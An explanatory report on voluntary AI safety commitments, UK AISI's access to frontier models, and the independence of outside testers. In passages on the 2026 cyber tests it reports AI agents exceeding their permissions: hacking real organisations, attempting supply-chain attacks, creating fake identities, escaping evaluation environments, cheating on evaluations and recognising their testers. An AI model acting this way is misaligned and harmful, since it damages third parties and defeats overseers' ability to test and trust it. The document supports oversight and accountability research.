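Four of these seven companies and four later signatories (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) got the point for external red-teaming. That is eight of 16, but the evidence behind the points varies a great deal. OpenAI had set up a standing network of outside experts, and Anthropic had worked with biosecurity specialists. Cohere and Nvidia got the point for taking part in one public exercise at DEF CON in August 2023. It cannot have tested the models on which they were otherwise scored, because those came out in 2024.

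Other companies may have done more without getting the point. IBM had hired an outside firm to red-team its Granite model, but the researchers withheld the point because IBM gave no details of how the work was done. Inflection had commissioned outside experts and was denied the point for the same reason. Amazon's result looks doubtful even on the paper's own evidence. Wang and colleagues report finding nothing relevant on its external red-teaming, yet they note under another indicator that Amazon reported using external red-teaming without giving the results.

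The researchers credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with covering every risk area in the commitments. Google's technical report on its Gemini models described red-teaming for many risks but not for the effects of tool use. Amazon and Meta had published no evidence of tests for tool use or self-replication, and Microsoft had published none for self-replication. The researchers were perhaps easier on Anthropic. To justify its point, they cite national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use or self-replication, though elsewhere they note that Anthropic had published evaluations of autonomous replication.

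OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only two companies credited with sharing non-public information with government. Both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. This went further than the commitments, which did not specifically require such access.

Three of the first seven companies had published the results of their adversarial tests. Google mentioned three kinds of external testing in its Gemini report but gave no results for any of them. Meta described its methods but not what it found. Readers therefore could not tell whether the attacks on either company's models had succeeded.

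On third-party reporting, the 16 companies averaged 34.4%, and eight scored zero. This scoring is probably too strict. The White House text let a company either create bounties, contests or prizes or add AI to an existing programme, but Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company that chose only one scored 50%. Google, Meta, Amazon and Adobe got that score for extending an existing programme, and Inflection got it for starting a new one. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept this commitment, including all seven original signatories.

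Even that more generous count is weak evidence of how much scrutiny followed. Anthropic's programme was invitation-only, and Inflection's was a closed pilot. Meta's covered privacy and security flaws in its language models, a scope that may exclude much of what a safety researcher would want to report. A bounty also does not protect researchers from legal action or a ban if the company dislikes how they found the flaw.

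### Why a zero does not prove a breach

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score zero because it had not kept a promise, because it had kept it but published nothing about it, or because the researchers missed a document. They note that, outside the commitment on public reports, companies had not generally promised to publish what they did. For example, only Anthropic got a point for a programme to detect staff who might steal or leak a model. Other companies may well have had such programmes but seen no advantage in publishing details that potential thieves could read.

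Silence is harder to excuse for red-teaming, because the companies had promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures in public reports. If Inflection had experts attack a model covered by the commitments and never described how, it may have kept the promise to test while breaking the promise to disclose. The scores cannot establish even that, because the red-teaming promises covered only models more powerful than the whole industry's frontier of July 2023. For Microsoft, the researchers looked at Phi-4, a small language model that did not clearly meet this condition. If it did not, Microsoft had promised nothing specific about testing it.

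The scores also cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The first seven companies averaged 69.0%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged less than 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already acting in line with the commitments. OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-4 before its release is consistent with this.

Several companies assessed their own compliance. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers disagreed because, if public documents were enough, that commitment would add little to the one on public reporting. Salesforce counted a bug bounty programme towards its commitments without specifying that it covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by keeping a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each commitment.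 The page does not prove that those actions were adequate, but critics can use it to decide what to check.

The public evidence up to the end of 2024 therefore gives only a partial answer. All seven original companies offered some kind of reward for reporting flaws, and at least four used outside red-teamers. Fewer than half published the results of adversarial tests, although the commitment on reports expressly called for it. The evidence does not show how many promises the companies broke, because the White House set up no way to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they have done about each commitment, and in particular what they changed because of it.

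### The executive order and its end

Biden followed the voluntary commitments in October 2023 with an executive order that placed mandatory requirements on companies. Developers of the most powerful models had to send the federal government reports that included the results of red-team tests. The government would thus have received evidence that the July commitments left to each company's own publications, though the public would not necessarily have seen it.

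Donald Trump cancelled the executive order in January 2025, soon after returning to office, which a president can do without asking Congress. The voluntary commitments remained in place because, as Wang and colleagues observe, nobody had formally undone them. But cancelling the order removed the most direct step toward the binding rules that were supposed to replace them.

### The accord of September 2026

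The next attempt was also voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day.) Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which had made the original promises in 2023, were not among the signatories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a document of two pages, one of them filled with signatures, that commits each company to four layers of control:

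1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from gaining access to other systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
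4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in two ways. The commitments required outside experts only for public releases, while the accord also covers training. This matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 began during testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from evaluation environments into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord also requires the board committee to see that the company remedies a bad result, though the company still decides what counts as a remedy and whether to hold back a release in the meantime.

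Unlike the red-teamers of 2023, the external auditor assesses the company's controls rather than the model. The auditor could find that the monitoring works as designed without independently testing whether the model can help someone build a weapon. An evaluator might do both, but the company may choose either. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the public. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the signatories expect their steps to give customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". Without published findings, that confidence would rest on the company's word that it had been audited.

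Most of the gaps from 2023 are still open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, but will meet regularly to develop standards. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells assessments of AI systems. In November, Desai (2026) wrote in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor could therefore accept a narrow task, leave out major risks and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for an assessment of the whole system. It might even have helped design the controls it was assessing.

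Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of business ties before work begins, independent review of the assessors' work, and reports that state what they leave out. These requirements would favour accredited firms such as hers. But her description of the problem holds even if one rejects her remedy, because two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different depth.

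The Trump administration treated the accord's voluntary nature as a virtue. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump said the companies understood they had to police themselves and called the accord "morally binding". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, whereas the White House had written in 2023 that new laws would be necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more guarded at the signing and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

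The accord at first gave no dates for its main steps. On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to set some. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's schedule. By 31 December, each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum internal standards for those controls and would aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards they would need.

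## What access did developers promise the UK Frontier AI Taskforce, and what did it get?

The British government wanted to test models itself, whereas the White House left each company to choose its own outside testers. The British team began in spring 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million of public money. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute that November, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Throughout, its access to closed models has depended on voluntary agreements with the developers.

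### How the promise changed from one telling to the next

On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), does not mention access to models. The three chief executives agreed only to "work closely" with the Taskforce. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which draws partly on people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak got each chief executive to agree that British officials could test their latest models before release. If so, the private promise was more definite than anything the government published at the time.

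On 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes. Six days later, the UK government's press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* repeated the phrase and specified that the access was for the Taskforce. On 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its first progress report that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access". It credited the announcement to Sunak, although he had not used the word "deep" in his speech.

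| Date in 2023 | Wording | When access would start | How much of the model it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | The companies will "work closely" with the Taskforce | Not stated | Not stated |
| 12 and 18 June | "Early or priority access" | Early by an unstated amount, or merely ahead of other users | Not stated |
| 7 September | "Deep model access" | Not stated | More than the surface, with no definition |

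Most listeners would take "early" access to mean access before the public release, but a company could meet that description by opening its model to officials the evening before, which is too little time for a serious test. "Priority" access means a higher place in the queue. OpenAI had launched the GPT-4 API that spring with a waiting list, so it could have given the government priority by moving officials to the top of the list for a model already on sale. Because Sunak joined the two words with "or", a company could choose the easier one. "Deep" access refers to how much of the model testers can see and change. It normally suggests at least fine-tuning or a view of the internals, but a company could provide it a year after releasing the model. None of the three terms entitled the Taskforce to publish its findings or obliged a company to wait for them.

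Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* reported that it was not clear what the companies would share, and cautioned that the government might not get complete access to the models and their code. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) also found the terms unclear. It warned that because Britain had no legal framework for AI, companies that worked closely with the government might influence how it approached the safety of their own products.

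TIME reports that the government had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the phrase meant. Officials did not know whether they would receive the weights. They also did not know whether they could run the models on government computers secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets, or would only get a link to a model on a company's machines, where the company's staff could watch.

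### Why the government wanted its own testers

The Taskforce argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". Hogarth used GPT-4 as his example when he appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He described the GPT-4 system card as a summary of OpenAI's own safety tests and its reasons for thinking the release appropriate. He called OpenAI's effort "really earnest", but objected that such a powerful technology had become too consequential for its makers to assess themselves.

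Hogarth also argued that the government has expertise that companies lack. Developers had been trying to work out how their software might help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack, but they lacked the government specialists who spend their careers preventing such attacks. A tester who knows where real attackers get stuck can judge which of a model's answers would help them. Hogarth wanted to bring developers and these specialists together, so the Taskforce's advisory board included both Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

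Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civic society, and doubted that AI researchers alone could design good safeguards. Hogarth answered that the Taskforce was starting with national security because mistakes there could do the most harm, and would cover other subjects later. That choice has limited what the public can learn, since findings about weapons are among the hardest to publish.

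The Taskforce planned to do more than send prompts. Its September report describes work on computing infrastructure so that its researchers could do fine-tuning and interpretability research. Hogarth told the Lords that assessing a model's risk to cybersecurity requires expertise in fine-tuning it and extending its capabilities. The government would need developers' cooperation to do such work on closed models, but not on open ones.

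The Taskforce also needed people. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department that housed it employed one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his doctorate to join. By mid-September the Taskforce had ten researchers, some of whom could have earned ten times as much in industry. It also brought in outside organisations, including ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, and the security firm Trail of Bits. By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the research team's capacity had tripled and that the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations.

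### The dispute over the weights

On 29 September, three weeks after the Taskforce said it had already been promised deep access, the Financial Times reported that officials were still negotiating for it. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023) summarises the report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. British officials wanted to examine how models from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked internally. The developers were reluctant because giving this access could disclose proprietary information or make them targets for cyberattacks, and no law required them to agree. According to Neowin's *UK government wants firms to explain the inner workings of their AIs*, the government wanted to inspect the models' weights, among other things. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*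 notes that no AI company had yet shown a government the inner workings of its technology.

According to the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto, Anthropic considered sharing weights a security risk and suggested that the government use the same API as its customers. Google DeepMind had not settled how it would give access. A government source called the matter tricky and said, "There is no button these companies can just press to make it happen." If this account is right, Anthropic's suggestion fell far short of deep access. A customer API alone does not provide early access either.

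TIME later reported that the government had asked for the weights outright, which the companies considered a complete nonstarter. They had spent millions of dollars to keep hostile actors from stealing their models, and feared that if they gave the weights to one government, many others, democratic or not, would ask for the same. According to TIME, officials then concluded that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They also thought it far more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to risk losing access altogether.

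A chat interface is enough to test whether a model gives dangerous help when prompted, but not to do the fine-tuning and interpretability work that the Taskforce had announced in September. The government had therefore either postponed that work or planned to do it on other models, and the access it could get determined which tests it ran on closed models.

The tests ran on the companies' computers, so staff who could watch the government's tests might adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour on the questions being asked. TIME reports that the companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not enter classified information. UK AISI did not control the machines, so it had to trust the companies to keep no logs.

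To avoid classified material, the testers use stand-ins. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that they can ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. He argued that if the model can design advanced experiments or give detailed advice for the harmless virus, it can do the same for the dangerous one. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model knows, but it doesn't test the safeguards. A model may help with the harmless virus and refuse to discuss the dangerous one, so testers have to examine refusals separately.

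### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park ended on 2 November 2023 with a statement on testing, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants in the statement were ten countries, the European Union, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Inflection, xAI and Mistral. China had signed the summit's general declaration but did not take part in this statement.

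The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that tests should cover potentially harmful capabilities, especially those that affect national security, and should take place before and after a model's release. No company promised to provide a particular model, a set number of weeks for testing or a specific level of access.

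In the statement, governments recognised an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models "developed within their countries". A government could do this without running the tests itself. On that wording, the American government had the main responsibility for the successors to GPT-4 and Claude, although the statement left every country free to protect its own citizens from models released there. Governments also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be available, provided they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", but nobody undertook to publish them.

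British officials described the agreement in stronger terms. In its press release, the UK government welcomed a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. Three months later, Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute* that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". The companies had accepted that external tests should come before release, but the statement did not reserve this testing for governments or give any government a right of access.

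The summit produced a permanent organisation to do the testing. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) and testing partnerships with Singapore and the new US AI Safety Institute. UK AISI's first milestone was to have tests ready for the models companies would release in 2024.

### What UK AISI received in its first year

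In February 2024 Hogarth announced that UK AISI had begun pre-deployment testing "on models from leading AI companies". In May the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) counted only one frontier model tested before deployment. It also reported "real engagement" from the leading companies, with more to follow.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cites press reports that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. The institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, saw this as evidence that the voluntary agreements were weakening.

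The two accounts are compatible, because UK AISI could truthfully announce that testing had begun even if only one of the four developers had provided a model. If the four included the three companies from Sunak's speech, at least two of those three had not given UK AISI what it asked for. It is harder to show that they broke a promise, because a company that had given officials quick access to a released model could argue that this was "priority access", and the Bletchley statement did not oblige it to submit anything.

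The progress report did not name the model that UK AISI had tested, but it was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that UK AISI had tested Gemini Ultra before its launch. The other two models that TIME names as tested before release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, came out after May. Two of TIME's sources said the test of Gemini Ultra found no significant new risks. The public learned of this reassuring result in January 2025, from unnamed sources rather than from UK AISI or Google.

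UK AISI published more about publicly available models. In April 2024 it tested several for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the ability to act on their own, and the strength of their safeguards. It found the safeguards vulnerable even to basic jailbreaks. These findings were useful, but outsiders with ordinary accounts could have found much the same.

The AI Security Institute published its first full reports on pre-deployment tests in late 2024, both written jointly with the American institute. The report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 19 November and the one on o1 on 18 December. TIME reports that the two institutes found the upgraded Claude better than any other model they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and that testers could "routinely" get round its safeguards.

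By then UK AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks", and that with the access UK AISI had, some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies. UK AISI lacked the equipment, expertise and permission to study the weights of frontier models. Irving said it would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it later needed them.

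### Deeper access without the weights

The companies gave UK AISI more access over the following year. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025 that UK AISI and its American counterpart had been helping them strengthen their safeguards. For this work, they supplied models, documentation, unreleased tools, and details of how the safeguards worked. Testers who know how a filter decides what to block can look for weaknesses in it directly instead of guessing, as a chat user must.

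UK AISI also began to get access to models at an earlier stage. In November 2025 it described alignment tests on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind that December and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. In July 2026 it reported that it had been attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems. Nobody had publicly promised this access, since the 2023 pledge did not clearly cover companies' monitors.

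Interpretability has progressed more slowly. UK AISI has published work on white-box methods since July 2025. But in January 2026, more than two years after the Taskforce announced its plans, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had used these methods on a closed model.

### The cyber tests of 2026

UK AISI published its most detailed results on closed models in 2026, and most of them concerned hacking. In the spring it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, which include finding flaws in software, breaking codes and attacking websites. On the expert-level tasks, the average success rates were as follows:

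| Model | Expert-level tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

UK AISI also runs longer tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, called The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in two of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

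Such scores also depend on how much computing the tester lets the model use. UK AISI reported in July that models can solve harder tasks when testers raise the usual limits. Someone with more money to spend on computing might therefore get better results from the same model than its published score shows.

Developers normally add cyber classifiers to a frontier model, which are filters that detect and block requests for help with hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that, as a "trusted testing partner", it can switch these off for its cyber tests to find out what the model itself can do. The testers then know that a refusal to help with hacking comes from the model. UK AISI acknowledges that the public cannot use models under these conditions, so a high score is evidence about the model's abilities and not about what a customer could get from the product.

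### When the test itself went wrong

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI had been running a routine exercise in which, according to OpenAI's own account, testers told AI agents to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. The instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The testers had switched off the cyber classifiers and given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

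Some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that on 4 August UK AISI disclosed 19 such actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said its model took two of them, which leaves 17 for Mythos 5. On 1 October UK AISI described changes to the security of its tests and the work that remained. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

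Developers who hesitate to give outsiders powerful models without safeguards can now point to this case. In 2023 they worried mainly that a government might let the weights leak. In this case the weights did not leak, and the harm came from a model that the testers had connected to the internet. The public also saw how UK AISI responded to its own failure. It published an account within a week and returned to it twice in October.

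### What the test of GPT-6 Astra added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the system card, OpenAI described it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and more likely to stay within the scope users authorised. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

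UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with the cyber classifiers off. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This shows that OpenAI's general description of Astra as the better-behaved model does not hold in every setting. OpenAI's figures could still be right, because the two organisations gave the model different tasks, and a model can behave better than its predecessor in everyday coding and worse in a hacking exercise.

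The system card had already included unfavourable results of this kind. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, compares the card with OpenAI's launch announcement. The announcement reported that in one test Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. It left out the card's independent evaluations, in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. People who read only the announcement would have got a much better impression of the model. UK AISI's own post appeared 25 days after the release.

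A test can also understate how badly a model would behave elsewhere if the model recognises the test. OpenAI mentions this limitation in its system card. In April, UK AISI examined part of the problem by putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, into one of its closed test environments. Despite the testers' precautions, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

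Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model UK AISI examined for cheating in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6%. UK AISI counts it as cheating when a model does something prohibited or outside the scope of the task in order to succeed. Readers can't tell from a score alone whether a model solved the problem or cheated, so they have to rely on UK AISI to have examined what the model did.

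### The case for secrecy, and what it costs the public

UK AISI often does not publish its results or say whether a company has acted on them. It cites security and intellectual property, according to TIME. The security argument is strong for some details. A prompt that gets past the safeguards against biological weapons would be as useful to an attacker as to a tester, at least until the developer fixes the weakness. A list of questions written by weapons specialists might reveal which steps the government considers hardest. Published questions can also end up in later models' training data and spoil the test. UK AISI had tried to keep its questions even from the developers for a similar reason.

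The argument about intellectual property is partly practical, because companies that give UK AISI unreleased tools and descriptions of their safeguards would probably stop if it published them, and it could not compel them to continue. Irving told TIME that it is hard to avoid wanting to preserve relationships with the companies "if you're in a purely voluntary regime". The wish to preserve those relationships might also discourage UK AISI from publishing a finding that was safe to reveal but embarrassing to a developer. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons led UK AISI to withhold a result.

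None of this is a good reason to conceal which models UK AISI has tested once they are on sale, which version it had, how long it had access, or whether the developer fixed a serious fault before release. A company may want to keep an unreleased model's existence secret, but that reason no longer applies after launch. UK AISI's 2026 cyber reports also make it harder to argue that results on dangerous capabilities must stay secret as a rule, because they included success rates without instructions for an attack.

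The public can learn little from UK AISI's silence about a model. As of 25 November 2026, the list of posts on its website ran from February 2024 to late October 2026, and no title or summary mentioned a Gemini model. Yet according to TIME, UK AISI tested Gemini Ultra before launch. A missing report therefore does not show that UK AISI never had the model, or whether a test went well or badly. If UK AISI tends to publish its more striking results, the published results will not be typical of what it finds.

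When UK AISI publishes its findings, readers can compare them with the developer's, as they could with Astra. They can also inspect some of its methods. In 2024 it released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and anyone can use it to test a publicly available model. Readers cannot repeat the most important tests, which depend on unpublished questions and on versions of the models without classifiers. They have to trust UK AISI on those tests, though it does not sell the model and has sometimes contradicted the developer.

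Even if results were published, outsiders still could not tell from them whether testing makes models safer. That depends on what a developer does with a bad result, and UK AISI cannot delay a release. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, told TIME that only governments can legitimately make the pivotal decisions about AI. Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not brought them to Parliament when TIME published its account in January 2025. Such rules could require developers to share information that they now provide by agreement.

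## Were the outside testers independent, and could they publish what they found?

UK AISI writes its own tests and lives on public money, but any developer can refuse to give it a model. Because testers can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, it helps to separate four powers:

- choosing what to test and how;
- owing neither the job nor the pay to the developer;
- publishing findings without the developer's approval;
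- getting access as of right, so that the developer cannot refuse.

If a developer keeps one of these four powers, the others can be of little use to outside testers. For example, testers who may publish everything they find have little to report if the company chose what they saw. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists much the same four powers as decisions over which a developer must give up some control. It builds on *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compared audits in fields ranging from nursing homes to company accounts.

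### What other industries have learned about auditors

Some of the best evidence concerns who pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the firm under audit did. Car owners who can choose their emissions-testing station tend to choose a lenient one, and they often stop using stations that fail their cars. Strict stations therefore lose customers, which lowers standards even if no station takes a bribe.

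The hope of further business can have the same effect. Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron while earning consulting fees from it, and Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. A later study found that financial auditors did poorer work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them. Inspectors were also more lenient with firms they had inspected before, according to an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits. But an auditor who stays with a firm also learns how it works, and the evidence on forcing auditors to rotate is mixed.

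Raji and colleagues also describe a study of audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers. The audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. The firm kept its audits confidential, so outside researchers could not check them.

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit, controlled its scope, and required anyone who wanted to read the results to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Raji and colleagues warn that an outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has few obligations once the audit is done.

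They admit that their evidence is selective and that the powers may matter only in combination. AI testers probably have more room for bias than vehicle inspectors, who have a legal limit to measure against.

### The six criteria of ASPIRE

Anderljung and colleagues, who include Bucknall and Trager, treat independence as one of six requirements for outside scrutiny. The initials spell ASPIRE:

- Access: testers need forms of access that Bucknall and Trager had already listed, such as fine-tuning, and also data from outside the company on the system's effects.
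- Searching attitude: testers should hunt for unknown faults as scientists would, because a developer can prepare for a fixed list of tests. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them.
- Proportionality: a model deserves more scrutiny if it is more capable, more novel or likely to affect more people. Aviation regulators likewise examine a new aircraft design more closely than a change to an old one.
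- Independence: the developer gives up some control over the four decisions.
- Resources: testers need enough time, money and computing power. The paper recommends at least six months of outside testing before the release of a frontier model, about what it says GPT-4 received.
- Expertise: testers need knowledge of many subjects and cultures. For biological weapons, perhaps only a few government specialists know enough.

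Two of these criteria conflict in practice. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to supply computing credits and enough money to attract top experts, yet they warn that a developer who controls testers' pay can press them for favorable treatment. To avoid this, Raji and colleagues suggest letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. Developers would then pay for audits without being able to deny an auditor its next contract over a harsh report.

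ASPIRE is a checklist for people designing a system of scrutiny. It sets few thresholds, and it does not specify how much control a developer may keep before a tester stops being independent.

### Testers who came by invitation

The outside experts OpenAI recruited to test GPT-4 had little independence by this standard. In September 2023, OpenAI set up a standing red-teaming network that made outside testing easier to arrange, but the company still chose the testers.

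Invited testers can still have some say over methods. OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing, in which the teams use their own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability, although OpenAI decides which laboratories to invite.

A review from October 2025 was much more tightly controlled. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to see whether it would become dangerous. METR (2025) examined OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI supplied guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post for review and approval. METR disclosed this condition at the top of the post, but readers could not tell whether OpenAI had insisted on any changes.

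The public red-teaming event at DEF CON in August 2023 gave developers less control over who tested their models, because it involved far more people than a company would normally hire. Participants still had no right to access the models, which the companies supplied voluntarily.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

Anyone with an account can choose a test, run it without the developer's money and publish the result. Invited testers mostly lack these freedoms. But uninvited researchers have only a customer's access, which the developer can end.

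The leading developers' terms of service prohibited many of the most useful tests, such as jailbreaks. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during research in the public interest, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. An artist whose case was already public showed that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Researchers suspended this way can lose hundreds of dollars in subscription fees that the company does not refund.

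Researchers also feared lawsuits. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows claims against people who bypass technical protections. It is unclear whether either law covers attacks that use only written prompts. But OpenAI had tried to get a copyright suit by the New York Times dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook had sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and that Instagram had threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

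Such threats can affect research even if nobody goes to court. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers chose to study milder attacks, delayed their work until others had gone first, or shared their findings only with close contacts. This account comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. It leaves out people who gave up on such research, so it cannot show how common the problem was.

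Their remedy is a safe harbour that protects researchers who act in good faith. The developer makes a legal promise not to sue them. It also makes a technical promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to have an independent party review applications for access, and to offer appeals to people it suspends. In return, researchers would test only the systems the developer has opened to them, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

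One objection to the legal promise is that criminals could call themselves researchers. A company that cannot ban someone who asks for bomb-making instructions in the name of science loses one of its main defences against misuse. Longpre and colleagues reply that the promise would depend on conduct, so a person who kept the instructions and used them would have broken the rules and could not claim protection. The promise also would not cover criminal liability, which a company has no power to waive.

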